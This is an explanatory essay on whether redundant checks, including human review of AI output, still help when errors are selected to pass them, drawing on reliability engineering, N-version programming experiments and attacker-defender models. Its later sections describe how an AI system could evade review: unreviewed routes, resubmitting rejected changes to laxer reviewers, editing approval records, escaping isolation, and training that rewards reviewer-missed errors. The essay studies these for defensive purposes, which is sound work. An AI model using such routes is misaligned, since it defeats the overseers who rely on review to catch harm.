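# Does a second check still help when errors are chosen to pass it? Redundancy, independent failure and human review of AI

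## Background: random failures, chosen failures and the case for a second check

Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from 25 per cent in October 2024, and that human developers then reviewed the code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said that engineers approve all of it, as Keegan reported for Sherwood News. If the AI introduces a fault, an engineer can catch it before it reaches users.

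In engineering, redundancy means having more than one part, person or procedure guard against the same failure, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. The usual argument for it is that if two safeguards each fail rarely and independently, both will hardly ever fail at once. Hospitals apply this reasoning to drug doses and aviation regulators apply it to aircraft, and it makes a second check of an AI system's work seem worthwhile too. But whether the safeguards fail independently depends on where the errors come from.

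### Checks and miss rates

A *check* is any step, human or automatic, that can stop an error before it does harm. Running automatic tests on new code is a check, and so is having an engineer read it. The *reviewer* is the person who checks an AI system's output or action. A check's *miss rate* is the share of errors it fails to catch. Pharmacists call this the "checking error rate", and Pharmacy Times (2003) put the average at about 5 per cent. Experimenters had planted mistakes in simulated orders and medication carts, and a second person, checking independently, found 93 to 97 per cent of them.

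A checker's miss rate depends on which errors are counted. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), lists a simulation in which emergency and critical-care nurses double-checked drugs for a patient with sepsis. The double check caught every wrong vial but only a third of the wrong doses. In another simulation, a second nurse working from a checklist caught 15 per cent of wrong-patient errors, and 80 per cent when the checklist prompted the nurse to verify the patient's identity. Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) describes an extreme case. Everything the checker had to verify was correct, and the fault was insulin in a syringe that nobody had asked her to look at. Even if she missed only one error in twenty overall, she would miss that one every time, however careful she was.

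The pharmacists' 5 per cent does not apply to people who review AI drafts either. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary-care doctors reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of them faulty. The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately address the errors. That range probably reflects differences between the four faulty drafts, in which case the miss rate was 65 to 75 per cent per draft. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reported that all but one of the 20 sent at least one reply that contained an error.

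Human review can do much better than that. *For the record*, a survey of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a finding that review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. According to the same survey, omissions may be particularly hard to catch. If a note leaves out an allergy, for example, there is no incorrect text for the reviewer to spot, as there would be with a wrong dose.

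### The product rule

Suppose that an error has to get past two checks before it does harm. A *joint miss* is an error that both fail to catch (or, where there are more than two checks, that every one of them fails to catch). Its probability is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

This much is always true. *Independent failure* is the special case in which the words after the comma make no difference: one check's missing an error makes it neither more nor less likely that the other misses it. The miss rates then simply multiply. For two checks that each miss one error in a thousand,

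1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

and the pair misses one error in a million. This is the product rule.

Suppose two checks each miss one error in a thousand. Out of a million errors, the first check misses a thousand, and only those reach the second. If they are no harder for the second check to catch than errors in general, it will miss one of them. If they are of a kind that it misses half the time, it will miss 500. The estimate of one missed error would then be too low by a factor of 500, even though neither check's miss rate over the full million had changed.

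A failure rate of one in a thousand is also generous for a person. Van den Brand and Groote, writing about programmers' mistakes, treat it as the best a highly trained human can do on a very simple task, and think one in a hundred or one in ten is more realistic for complex work. Two independent reviewers who each miss one error in ten would together miss one in a hundred, which is ten times better than one reviewer but still far from one in a million.

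The rule matters in engineering because it supplies reliability figures that nobody could get by testing. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of redundancy in aviation regulation, notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration expects each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, or about 114,000 years. If one component has a 0.0001 probability of failing over some period, two independent ones have a probability of 0.0001 squared, or 0.00000001, of both failing in it. This calculated ten-thousandfold improvement requires no extra testing, but it depends on the components being independent, by which Downer means that the chances of one element failing are not linked in any way to the chances of the other failing. He considers that assumption far from safe.

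People also multiply rates when there is only one check. ISMP reasons that if staff make an error in one case out of ten, and a double check catches 95 per cent of errors, the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With only one check, independence between checks is not an issue, but the calculation is right only if the check misses 5 per cent of the errors these particular staff make. The same condition applies when someone multiplies an AI system's error rate by a reviewer's miss rate, so the miss rate should be measured on errors like the system's own.

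ISMP considers a double check independent when two people work separately and neither knows the other's result. If a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and asks a colleague to confirm that this is five units of insulin, the check is not independent, because the colleague knows what answer to expect. Working separately catches some errors better than others. A second person will rarely make exactly the same random mistake in calculating a dose, but a badly designed label that misled the first person can also mislead the second.

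### Safety engineering and security engineering

Safety engineers treat failures as events that occur at some rate. *Schneider on Security* attributes component failures to natural causes whose rates no one can control, such as earthquakes, thunderstorms and stray alpha particles striking computer chips. Operators' errors vary with their training, their competence and the design of the controls. Design errors vary with the size and complexity of the system relative to the skill of its developers. None of these causes depends on the state of the defences; lightning, for example, is no more likely to strike when the backup generator is out of order.

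These frequencies can still mislead, because one event may disable several safeguards together. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, points out that no amount of redundancy brings the total risk below the probability of such an event. But an engineer can try to estimate how often the shared event occurs and add that to the sum.

Security engineers start from a person who wants the system to fail. *Programming Satan's computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes this problem in the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify their users. An exchange may involve only two to five messages, yet researchers routinely found bugs in well-known ones years after publication, because an opponent could alter the messages at will. The designer in effect has to program a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient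 possible moment" (Anderson and Needham, 1995). Bruce Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001), contrasts Satan's computer with Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. He writes that a reliable program has to withstand random errors and mistakes, while a secure program has to withstand an intelligent adversary who keeps trying new ways to subvert it.

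*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) gives an example of how a check that catches nearly all random errors can miss every error chosen to pass it. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a number that she computes from the message by a publicly known rule. Bob repeats the computation and rejects the message if the numbers differ. A checksum of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a message that noise has scrambled completely will match its checksum by luck about once in 4.3 billion times. Suppose Eve intercepts the message, alters it, computes a new checksum by the same public rule, and sends both on. Bob's check will miss her change every time. To stop her, Alice needs a code that she computes with a secret key, so that Eve cannot produce a matching one.

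The same reversal affects redundancy. In *How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?*, Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues (2006) studied services that run on several servers to survive the loss of some, and they consider it quite reasonable to assume that accidental failures, which are rare in components of decent quality, are independent. They reject that assumption for attacks, because an attacker may target several servers together, and if the servers are identical, an attack that works on one works on all. According to *Reliability and Security* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the security researcher Crispin Cowan concluded more broadly that redundancy can deal with random faults, but that flaws induced by attackers need different protections.

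Safety and security engineers therefore need different kinds of evidence. In Anderson's lecture slides, *Safety and Security*, a safety engineer analyses hazards and builds a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, while a security engineer writes a threat model, an account of who might attack and how, and derives from it a policy that the system must enforce. Failure statistics can supply much of the evidence for a safety case. Anderson's rough measure for security, given in his textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), is whether capable and motivated people have tried hard enough to break the system. He thinks reviews by people who want the system to pass are essentially useless by comparison.

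Driscoll (2016), in *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that accidental and malicious failures become indistinguishable where the tolerated failure rate is very low, because over enough hours chance can produce the worst thing a human adversary could do. Driscoll concludes that a system correctly designed for safety already covers the security threats that matter to safety, except for coordinated attacks against independent components. That exception is a large one for anyone who relies on the product rule, because two safeguards whose accidental failures are unrelated may still fail together if somebody attacks both.

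### Adversarial selection

*Adversarial selection* is any process, deliberate or not, that makes the errors reaching a check more likely to be ones the check misses. It can do this without adding errors or weakening the check. Suppose errors come in a thousand equally common kinds, and a check catches all but one kind. Its miss rate is one in a thousand. If only errors of that one kind now reach the check, its miss rate rises to 100%, but inspecting the check would show no change.

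Eve selects on purpose, but the definition doesn't require purpose because the same shift can happen without it. Ordinary software testing produces a mild version, because programmers fix the bugs that their tests reveal, and the bugs that remain are disproportionately ones that those tests do not reach. Anderson's chapter makes the related point that how long a program runs before a tester sees it fail gives virtually no further information about how it will perform in another environment.

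Training an AI system can have the same effect. If training rewards whatever a reviewer approves, an error the reviewer misses receives the same reward as correct work. Training then discourages only the errors the reviewer catches, and may even encourage the others. This can happen even if the system has no wish to deceive and no idea that a reviewer exists.

The calculations used to justify human review of AI come mostly from safety engineering, where errors don't depend on who will check for them. Does the case for redundant human review still hold if a capable system's errors depend on what the reviewer can see?

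## Why redundant checks fail together even without an adversary

Even without an adversary, one condition can defeat several checks at once, which is called a *common-cause failure*. The condition may be physical. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions a crash in which a single mode of vibration upset all three parts of a triply redundant aircraft system. The condition may also be something ordinary, such as a misleading drug label.

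### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often allow for common causes with a single number, the *beta factor*. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines it as the probability that, if one channel fails, the others have failed too from a common cause. A channel is one of the redundant units, such as a pump or a computer. If two checks each miss a thousand errors in a million, the product rule predicts one joint miss. With a beta factor of 0.1, a tenth of each check's misses, or 100, would be common to both.

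Real beta factors may well be of that size. Littlewood cites a 1981 report on hardware by Bourne and colleagues, who claimed to have some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. They considered a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in a thousand demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail 18 times in a thousand. With common causes included, each could fail only about five times in a thousand.

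The beta factor changes what engineers gain by improving each channel. Under the product rule, halving both miss rates cuts joint misses to a quarter. If a fixed share of failures (beta) has a common cause, the same improvement cuts joint misses only to about half. Littlewood doubts that the share stays fixed, because extra effort might remove mostly the faults found in only one channel and leave the common ones, so that beta rises as the channels get better. He found little hard evidence either way.

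### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

A spare pump helps because two pumps wear out at different times. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so the success of redundant hardware does not automatically carry over to software, as Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) point out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed *N-version programming* as a remedy. Several teams write the same program without contact, all the versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority's answer. The gain in reliability depends on the versions rarely failing on the same input, and people who calculated it usually assumed that the versions failed independently.

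In the mid-1980s Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had cleared of many ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every program.

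They ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust. The programs were very reliable individually: six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, when 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

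Programs written 3,000 miles apart still failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on 936, including all 323. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot about 180. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but sometimes gives the wrong answer when the computer rounds. Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar.

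Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They also suggest that testing may remove the random slips peculiar to one programmer but leave the misconceptions that many programmers share. A person who writes tests may have the same misconceptions.

### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students. They objected that the programmers were students following no prescribed method, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They argued that proper discipline would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. They cited a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages that had found very few identical faults.

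Knight and Leveson wrote *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* nearly five years after first publishing their results. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, a lower rate than any reported in the UCLA experiments. They could find no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. Counting identical faults doesn't test for it, because different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's own programs, many of the coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the code.

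NASA sponsored a further experiment with 20 programs from four universities, and it too led researchers to reject the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, was among those who reported it.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives a more technical reason to be cautious about the size of the effect. The anti-missile problem contains many conditions of the form "A or B or C". If a program gets A wrong, the result is still right whenever B or C is true. The mistake affects the result only when B and C are both false, which happens on the same occasions for every program. Bishop estimates that this masking could multiply coincident failures by ten or a hundred, and suggests that the anti-missile problem may be something of a worst case. But the NASA programs offered little scope for masking, and their failures also coincided.

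The critics' objections to the method were better supported. In a later flight-control experiment with tighter procedures and much more acceptance testing, Bishop found fewer shared faults, and groups of three programs failed on average about 13 times less often than single programs. The improvement in the NASA experiment was only fourfold. Careful development can evidently reduce shared faults, but that does not justify assuming that programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for their particular problem, and that nobody should rely on it for critical systems without further evidence.

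### How varying difficulty makes checks fail together

Littlewood illustrates the basic mechanism with two emergency cooling pumps, only one of which has to start. Suppose each fails to start one time in ten. If every occasion is equally demanding, both fail one time in a hundred. Now suppose one occasion in ten is so stressful that no pump of this type can start, and every pump starts on all the others. Each pump still fails one time in ten and still has no effect on the other, but they now always fail together, so the second pump is useless.

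Eckhardt and Lee worked out the corresponding mathematics for software in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller generalised it in 1989. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes both models. In these models, x is an input to a program and θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn at random from all those the developers might have written fails on x. The same algebra works if x is an error and θ(x) is the probability that a check misses it. Researchers have already applied the models to methods of removing faults, security, and systems that combine people and machines (Salako and Strigini, 2013, *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*).

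Let check A miss error x with probability θ_A(x), and check B with probability θ_B(x). Assume that the checks work separately, so that for any particular error one check's result has no bearing on the other's. Then

P(both miss x) = θ_A(x) × θ_B(x).

To get the rate of joint misses, average this over all the errors that reach the checks, counting each kind of error as often as it occurs. Call the averages of θ_A and θ_B over the same errors Q_A and Q_B. These are the checks' ordinary miss rates. For each error, write θ_A(x) as Q_A + d_A(x), where d_A(x) is the amount by which this error is harder or easier than average for check A, and do the same for B. Multiplying out gives

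θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) = Q_A Q_B + Q_A d_B(x) + Q_B d_A(x) + d_A(x) d_B(x).

Deviations from an average themselves average to zero, so the two middle terms vanish. The average of the last term is by definition the covariance of θ_A and θ_B, which leaves

P(both miss) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The first term is the result given by the product rule. The covariance is positive if errors that are harder than average for one check to catch tend to be harder than average for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier.

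Eckhardt and Lee considered versions from the same development process. For checks, this means that θ_A and θ_B are the same function, as they would be for two reviewers with the same training and instructions. The covariance then becomes the variance of θ, which is positive unless every error is equally hard. Two such checks will therefore miss the same errors more often than the product rule predicts, even if they never communicate.

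Suppose that 90 per cent of errors are easy and 10 per cent are hard, and that each of two similar checks misses 5 per cent of the easy errors and 55 per cent of the hard ones. Each check's overall miss rate is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10,

or 10 per cent, so the product rule predicts that both will miss 1 per cent. The true figure is

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325,

or 3.25 per cent. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the covariance. For 10,000 errors the numbers are as follows:

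| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that reach the first check | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors that the first check misses | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Errors that both checks miss | 22.5 | 302.5 | 325 |

Hard errors make up a tenth of what the first check receives but more than half of what it misses. The second check therefore receives a much harder set of errors and misses 32.5 per cent of them instead of 10. Of the errors that both miss, 93 per cent are hard, so a third check of the same kind would stop only about half of them. After three checks, 1.7 per cent of errors would remain, whereas the product rule predicts 0.1 per cent.

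The calculation assumes that neither checker knows the other's result. If one does, the joint miss rate can be even higher. Salako and Strigini consider perfect isolation unlikely even for software teams, because developers read the same textbooks and receive the same corrections to the specification.

### Better than independence

Littlewood and Miller dropped the requirement that both versions come from the same process. When the processes differ, θ_A and θ_B can differ too, and their covariance can be negative. In the example, the second check could instead miss 11 per cent of easy errors and 1 per cent of hard ones, which would keep its overall miss rate at 10 per cent. The first check still misses 450 easy and 550 hard errors out of 10,000, and the new check would miss 49.5 and 5.5 of these. Only 55 errors would get past both, compared with 325 for two similar checks and 100 under independence.

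Bishop describes a real case from a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs to shut down a nuclear reactor. In one pair of faults, the first program's wrong answers were always 1 and the second's were always 0, so the two never failed together, because the right answer could not be both. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) report in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that experiments combining different procedures for finding software faults have also had better results than independence would predict. Finding faults is closer to what a reviewer does. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini nevertheless see no way at present to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application.

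A different second check can be less useful than a second copy of the first. If the different check is much weaker overall, it may miss more of the errors that get past the first check than the copy would.

### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

*Diversity* means deliberately making redundant checks different to keep them from missing the same errors. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to do this.

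*Separation* means isolating the redundant parts from as many shared influences as possible. Engineers give hardware channels separate power supplies, and managers keep programming teams apart so that one team's misunderstanding does not spread to another. At best, separation would make failures independent, and even that is out of reach while some errors are harder than others. It also doesn't help against a mistake in what everyone receives. When researchers compared the three finished programs in the reactor project, all the remaining faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the specification, and two of those faults appeared in two of the programs. Separation can also have drawbacks. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

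*Forced diversity* makes redundant parts respond differently to the influences they cannot avoid sharing. A manager might require two teams to use different algorithms for the same function, so that a difficult passage in the specification is less likely to lead both into the same mistake. Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, this improves the average pair of programs. How much it helps depends on whether the difference affects what people find difficult. For example, Bishop found that the choice of programming language had little to do with how many faults the programs shared.

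*Tailored diversity* requires knowing where each part is weak. To keep a system running through a wide range of temperatures, an engineer can choose one component that is most reliable in the cold and another that is most reliable in the heat. Littlewood and Strigini say that each layer of defence should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. The replacement check in the example above, which catches nearly all the hard errors, is tailored in this sense. Software developers rarely attempt tailored diversity because they seldom know in advance which faults to expect.

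Language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions again for that reason. But these versions can still have the same faults, since language models may share blind spots just as programmers do.

### What redundancy still buys

A second check can still help when failures are correlated. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that systems built from diverse versions were much more reliable on average than single versions, even though the versions' failures were strongly correlated. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs failed on 0.004 per cent of inputs, compared with 0.07 per cent for single programs. In the example with two similar checks, the second stops more than two thirds of the errors that the first misses.

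These are averages, and some of Knight and Leveson's groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, because two bad programs can outvote a good one. When an error instead has to get past two checks in succession, the pair misses no more than the better check would alone, provided that adding the second does not make the first less careful.

Finding out how much less the pair misses than a single check requires testing the two together, which the product rule had seemed to make unnecessary. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculate that to be 99 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand demands, testers must see it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure, and about 46,000 for once in ten thousand. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no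 experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. Testing is feasible for more modest claims, but the test has to contain easy and hard errors in the proportions that will occur in use, and its result no longer applies if the checks later receive a larger share of hard ones.

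## When an adversary needs to beat one check and when it must beat them all

An adversary does not send a representative mix of easy and hard errors. The familiar maxim that a defence is only as good as its weakest check, because attackers will target that check, holds only for some arrangements of checks.

### Alternative routes and successive checks

Suppose a thief can copy a company's customer file from its website, a backup or an employee's laptop. These are *alternative routes*, meaning separate ways to the same harm, each with its own check, so the thief has to get past only one. Suppose also that the three checks miss 1, 2 and 20 per cent of attempts respectively. A thief who knows this will try the laptop and succeed one time in five. If the company cuts the miss rates for the website and the backup by 90 per cent, the thief's chance is still 20 per cent, so the spending gives no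 protection against this thief. The company would have done better to improve the laptop's check until it missed only 2 per cent of attempts, the backup's original rate.

The maxim assumes that the thief knows which route is weakest and can use it. A thief who picked a route at random would succeed about 8 per cent of the time, and improving any of the three checks would lower that rate.

*Successive checks* are checks that an error must all pass to do harm. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of error, and an automatic test always misses 100 of them while a human reviewer always misses 10. The adversary needs a kind of error that both miss, so beating the test, which is the weaker check, isn't enough. If both miss no kind in common, the adversary can't succeed. If they both miss exactly one, the adversary has to find it. Improving the test until it misses only 50 kinds would then help only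 if it now catches that kind. A third check that misses half of all kinds would stop this adversary completely if it caught that kind.

Reliability engineers call a system *series* if it fails when any one component fails, and *parallel* if it fails only when all of them do. These names are confusing here because successive checks form a parallel system, even though an error meets them in sequence, since any one of them can stop it. Alternative routes form a series system.

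### Thirteen servers

The same set of machines can be either kind of system, depending on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the internet's root name servers, which sit at the top of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. There were 13 of them in 2004, and any one was meant to be enough to keep the service going. Fires and floods at different sites are close to independent, so they are extremely unlikely to take out all 13. Attacking all the buildings would take nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one. Distance can make simultaneous losses even less likely than they would be if the attacks were independent, since an enemy with few people is unlikely to be able to attack two distant sites at once.

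Distance matters much less to someone attacking over the network. An attacker who takes over enough other people's computers can flood all 13 servers with traffic for far less than 13 times the effort of flooding one. An attacker who wants to break in unnoticed and corrupt the data has to guess 13 passwords if each server has its own well-chosen one, which takes 13 times the effort of guessing one. But if the attacker discovers one defect that opens a back door in every server, breaking into the other 12 takes almost no extra effort. Running different software on different servers would reduce that risk.

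The attacker might also be able to subtly corrupt the whole set by breaking into any one of the 13 servers. Adding a fourteenth would then give the attacker one more place to try.

### One system, two kinds of attack

A system can also be series for one attacker and parallel for another. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, analysed a motor controller that receives sensor readings over three encrypted channels and follows the majority. A spy can read the data with the key to any one channel, but a saboteur needs the keys to two to make the controller act on false readings.

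They first supposed that the attacker finds keys by trying candidates from a limited list. If all the channels share one key, searching a fraction τ of the list succeeds with probability τ. If the keys differ, the attacker's best plan is to search for one key until it is found, then search for another. This plan succeeds if the two keys' positions in the list, written as fractions of its length, add up to no more than τ. Each position is random, so for τ up to 1 the probability of success is τ²/2.

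For a 20 per cent chance of success, the saboteur must therefore search a fifth of the list if the channels share a key and about 63 per cent of it if they don't, more than three times as much work. Separate keys require about ten times as much work for a 2 per cent chance, but only twice as much for certainty. A second key adds a lot to reasonably strong encryption and very little to weak encryption. Using different keys makes no difference to the spy, who needs only one.

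If the encryption product itself has a serious flaw that the attacker knows about, three channels with the same product are as vulnerable as one. Suppose one of the five products on the market is secretly flawed. A designer who uses a single product throughout has a one-in-five chance of picking the flawed one and losing to both the spy and the saboteur. With three different products, the saboteur can never control a majority, but the chance that the spy can read at least one channel rises to three in five. Gashi and colleagues still expect different products to be the better choice for most controllers that sophisticated saboteurs might target, because sabotage can cause costly accidents.

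### Attackers and defenders with limited budgets

Hausken (2007), *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, models a defender and an attacker who each decide how much effort to put into each component. In the simplest version, a component survives with probability t/(t + T), where t is the defender's effort on it and T is the attacker's. In one example, a series system has two components and a unit of attack costs twice as much as a unit of defence. When both sides choose their best levels of effort, each component survives with probability 2/3 and the system with probability 4/9. After subtracting the cost of effort, the defender is left with 4/27 of the system's value to them, and the attacker with 7/27 of the value they place on destroying it.

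The attacker does better than the defender despite paying double, because one success is enough, while the defender has to protect both components. If one component is hard to attack, the attacker can also shift effort to the other. Hausken shows that the roles are reversed in a parallel system, so a defender who pays double would do better there.

The defender of a parallel system still has to choose between buying more components and protecting each one better. Levitin and Hausken, in *Redundancy vs. Protection in Defending Parallel Systems Against Unintentional and Intentional Impacts*, studied this choice for a system that survives as long as one component does. Some protection works against both accidents and attacks, and some against only one. If an accident comes first, the attacker can see what it destroyed and concentrates on what is left. Levitin and Hausken give a method for finding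 the budget split that makes the system least vulnerable in a given case, but they do not recommend one fixed split.

Xiao and Peng (2018), in *Trade-Off Between Redundancy, Protection, and Imperfect False Targets in Defending Parallel Systems*, give a formula of the kind such models use, and a simplified version shows how the trade-off works. The defender and the attacker each have a budget of 1. Each component uses 0.1 of the defender's budget, and the defender divides the rest equally among the components to protect them. The attacker must destroy every component and spreads its effort evenly across them.

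| Components | Protection for each | Chance of losing each one | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 56% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 67% | 13% |
| 8 | 0.025 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Five components are best here, with half the defender's budget spent on redundancy and half on protection. If an accident destroys three of them before the attack, the attacker can spend their whole budget on the remaining two, and the chance of losing the system rises from 13 to 69 per cent. A defender who relies on the same spare components against both accidents and attacks may lose them to an accident before an attack comes.

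The same choice arises with checks, since a company can hire a second reviewer or give the first one more time. However, Xiao and Peng assume that a single attack can destroy at most one component, and the calculation above relies on that too. The back door in the root servers breaks this assumption. A *blind spot*, a kind of error that a check systematically misses, also breaks it if several reviewers share it.

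### When the checks are people

People who check the same thing may also adjust their effort in response to one another's. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* studies this with three models that the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared in 1983, and illustrates them with city walls. In the *total effort* model, the wall's strength depends on the sum of everyone's work. In the *weakest link* model, the wall varies in height and only its lowest point matters. In the *best shot* model, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

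The weakest link model fits alternative routes, where an adversary needs to beat only one check. Of the three models, best shot is the closest to successive checks, where the adversary must beat them all. The fit is exact when the best check catches everything the others catch. If the checks have different blind spots, they catch more together than the best one would alone.

In Varian's model, each person chooses an effort x to maximise vP − cx, where P is the probability that the system works, v is what that person gains if it works, and c is their cost per unit of effort. Under best shot, the person with the highest ratio of v to c does all the work. Under weakest link, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort, so the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone. If people's costs differ, adding more people makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the lowest ratio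 in a larger group is likely to be lower.

The order in which people act matters too. Under total effort and best shot, someone who goes first may do nothing and leave the work to the next person. Varian finds that reliability is then no higher than when both act at once, and is lower when the person who cares more goes first and leaves the job to the one who cares less. He therefore recommends that the person with the lower ratio go first. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argues that this sort of free riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable than one with less. The underlying models have some experimental support. In *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989), subjects who chose in turn behaved much as all three models predict, while those who chose simultaneously only partly reached the theoretical ideal.

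### When human review is a successive check

Human review is a successive check only for actions that cannot take effect without the reviewer's approval. If an AI system can cause the same harm without review, the reviewed and unreviewed routes are alternatives, and review gives no protection against an adversary who can use the unreviewed one.

Suppose an engineer must approve an AI system's changes to a program, but the system can also run scripts directly on the company's servers, where only an automatic filter checks them. The engineer misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and the filter misses 30 per cent. If 95 per cent of accidental errors go to the engineer and 5 per cent to the filter, 11 per cent get through overall. The company then adds a second engineer, who also misses 10 per cent, independently of the first. Now only about 2.5 per cent of accidental errors get through, less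 than a quarter as many as before. But an adversary that can choose its route will use a script and still succeed 30 per cent of the time, and the company could not learn this from its improved accident record.

The approval rule can also mean that an error only has to get past one reviewer. Suppose five engineers each miss 10 per cent of errors, independently. If all five must approve a change, the product rule gives a joint miss rate of one in 100,000. If any one of them can approve it, and the AI system may resubmit a rejected change to the next engineer, an error has a 41 per cent chance of getting through. This can happen even if the system isn't trying to evade review, as long as it keeps resubmitting. A system that could predict which engineer was most likely to miss a particular error could submit the change to that engineer first.

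Exemptions for small or urgent changes also create a route around review. If the AI system can edit the record of what the engineers have approved, it can get past all five engineers at once, much as corrupting one root server could corrupt the whole service.

An outer barrier can help when it is impractical to put a reviewer on every route. *Individual versus overarching protection against strategic attacks* analyses systems in which an attacker must break through a shared layer of protection before reaching the individual components. For an AI system, this layer could be an isolated computing environment with no direct access to the company's servers. The AI would have to get out of that environment before it could use an unreviewed route, and then get past whatever guards that route. If the company has closed every way around the reviewer, an adversary has to find an error that the reviewer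 and all the other checks miss.

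## How selection changes the chance that every check misses

The covariance formula gives the chance that two checks both miss an error, averaged over the errors that arrive. Littlewood and Strigini note that when the errors are attacks, the attackers control the mix of errors.

### From an average to a maximum

Let p(x) be the share of arriving errors that are of kind x. As before, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the probabilities that checks A and B miss such an error. Then

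P(both miss) = the sum, over all kinds x, of p(x) × θ_A(x) × θ_B(x).

With accidental errors, p(x) depends on how people and machines happen to go wrong. An adversary who knows how the checks perform can send only the kind of error with the largest product, so that

P(both miss) = the largest value of θ_A(x) × θ_B(x).

In the earlier example, where two similar checks each missed 55 per cent of hard errors, 3.25 per cent of accidental errors got past both. If an adversary sends only hard errors, the figure rises to 0.55², or 30.25 per cent. An adversary who can only partly tell hard errors from easy ones will do less well:

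| Hard errors as a share of all errors sent | First check misses | Both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.25% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 15.25% | 49% |
| 100% | 55% | 30.25% | 45% |

Even in the worst case, the second check stops 45 per cent of the errors the first misses. Anyone relying on its average miss rate of 10 per cent would expect it to stop 90 per cent.

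If every error is hard, the covariance is zero and the chance that both checks miss is exactly 55 per cent times 55 per cent, as the product rule says. Using 10 per cent would be a mistake, because that was each check's miss rate on a mix of errors that the adversary doesn't send.

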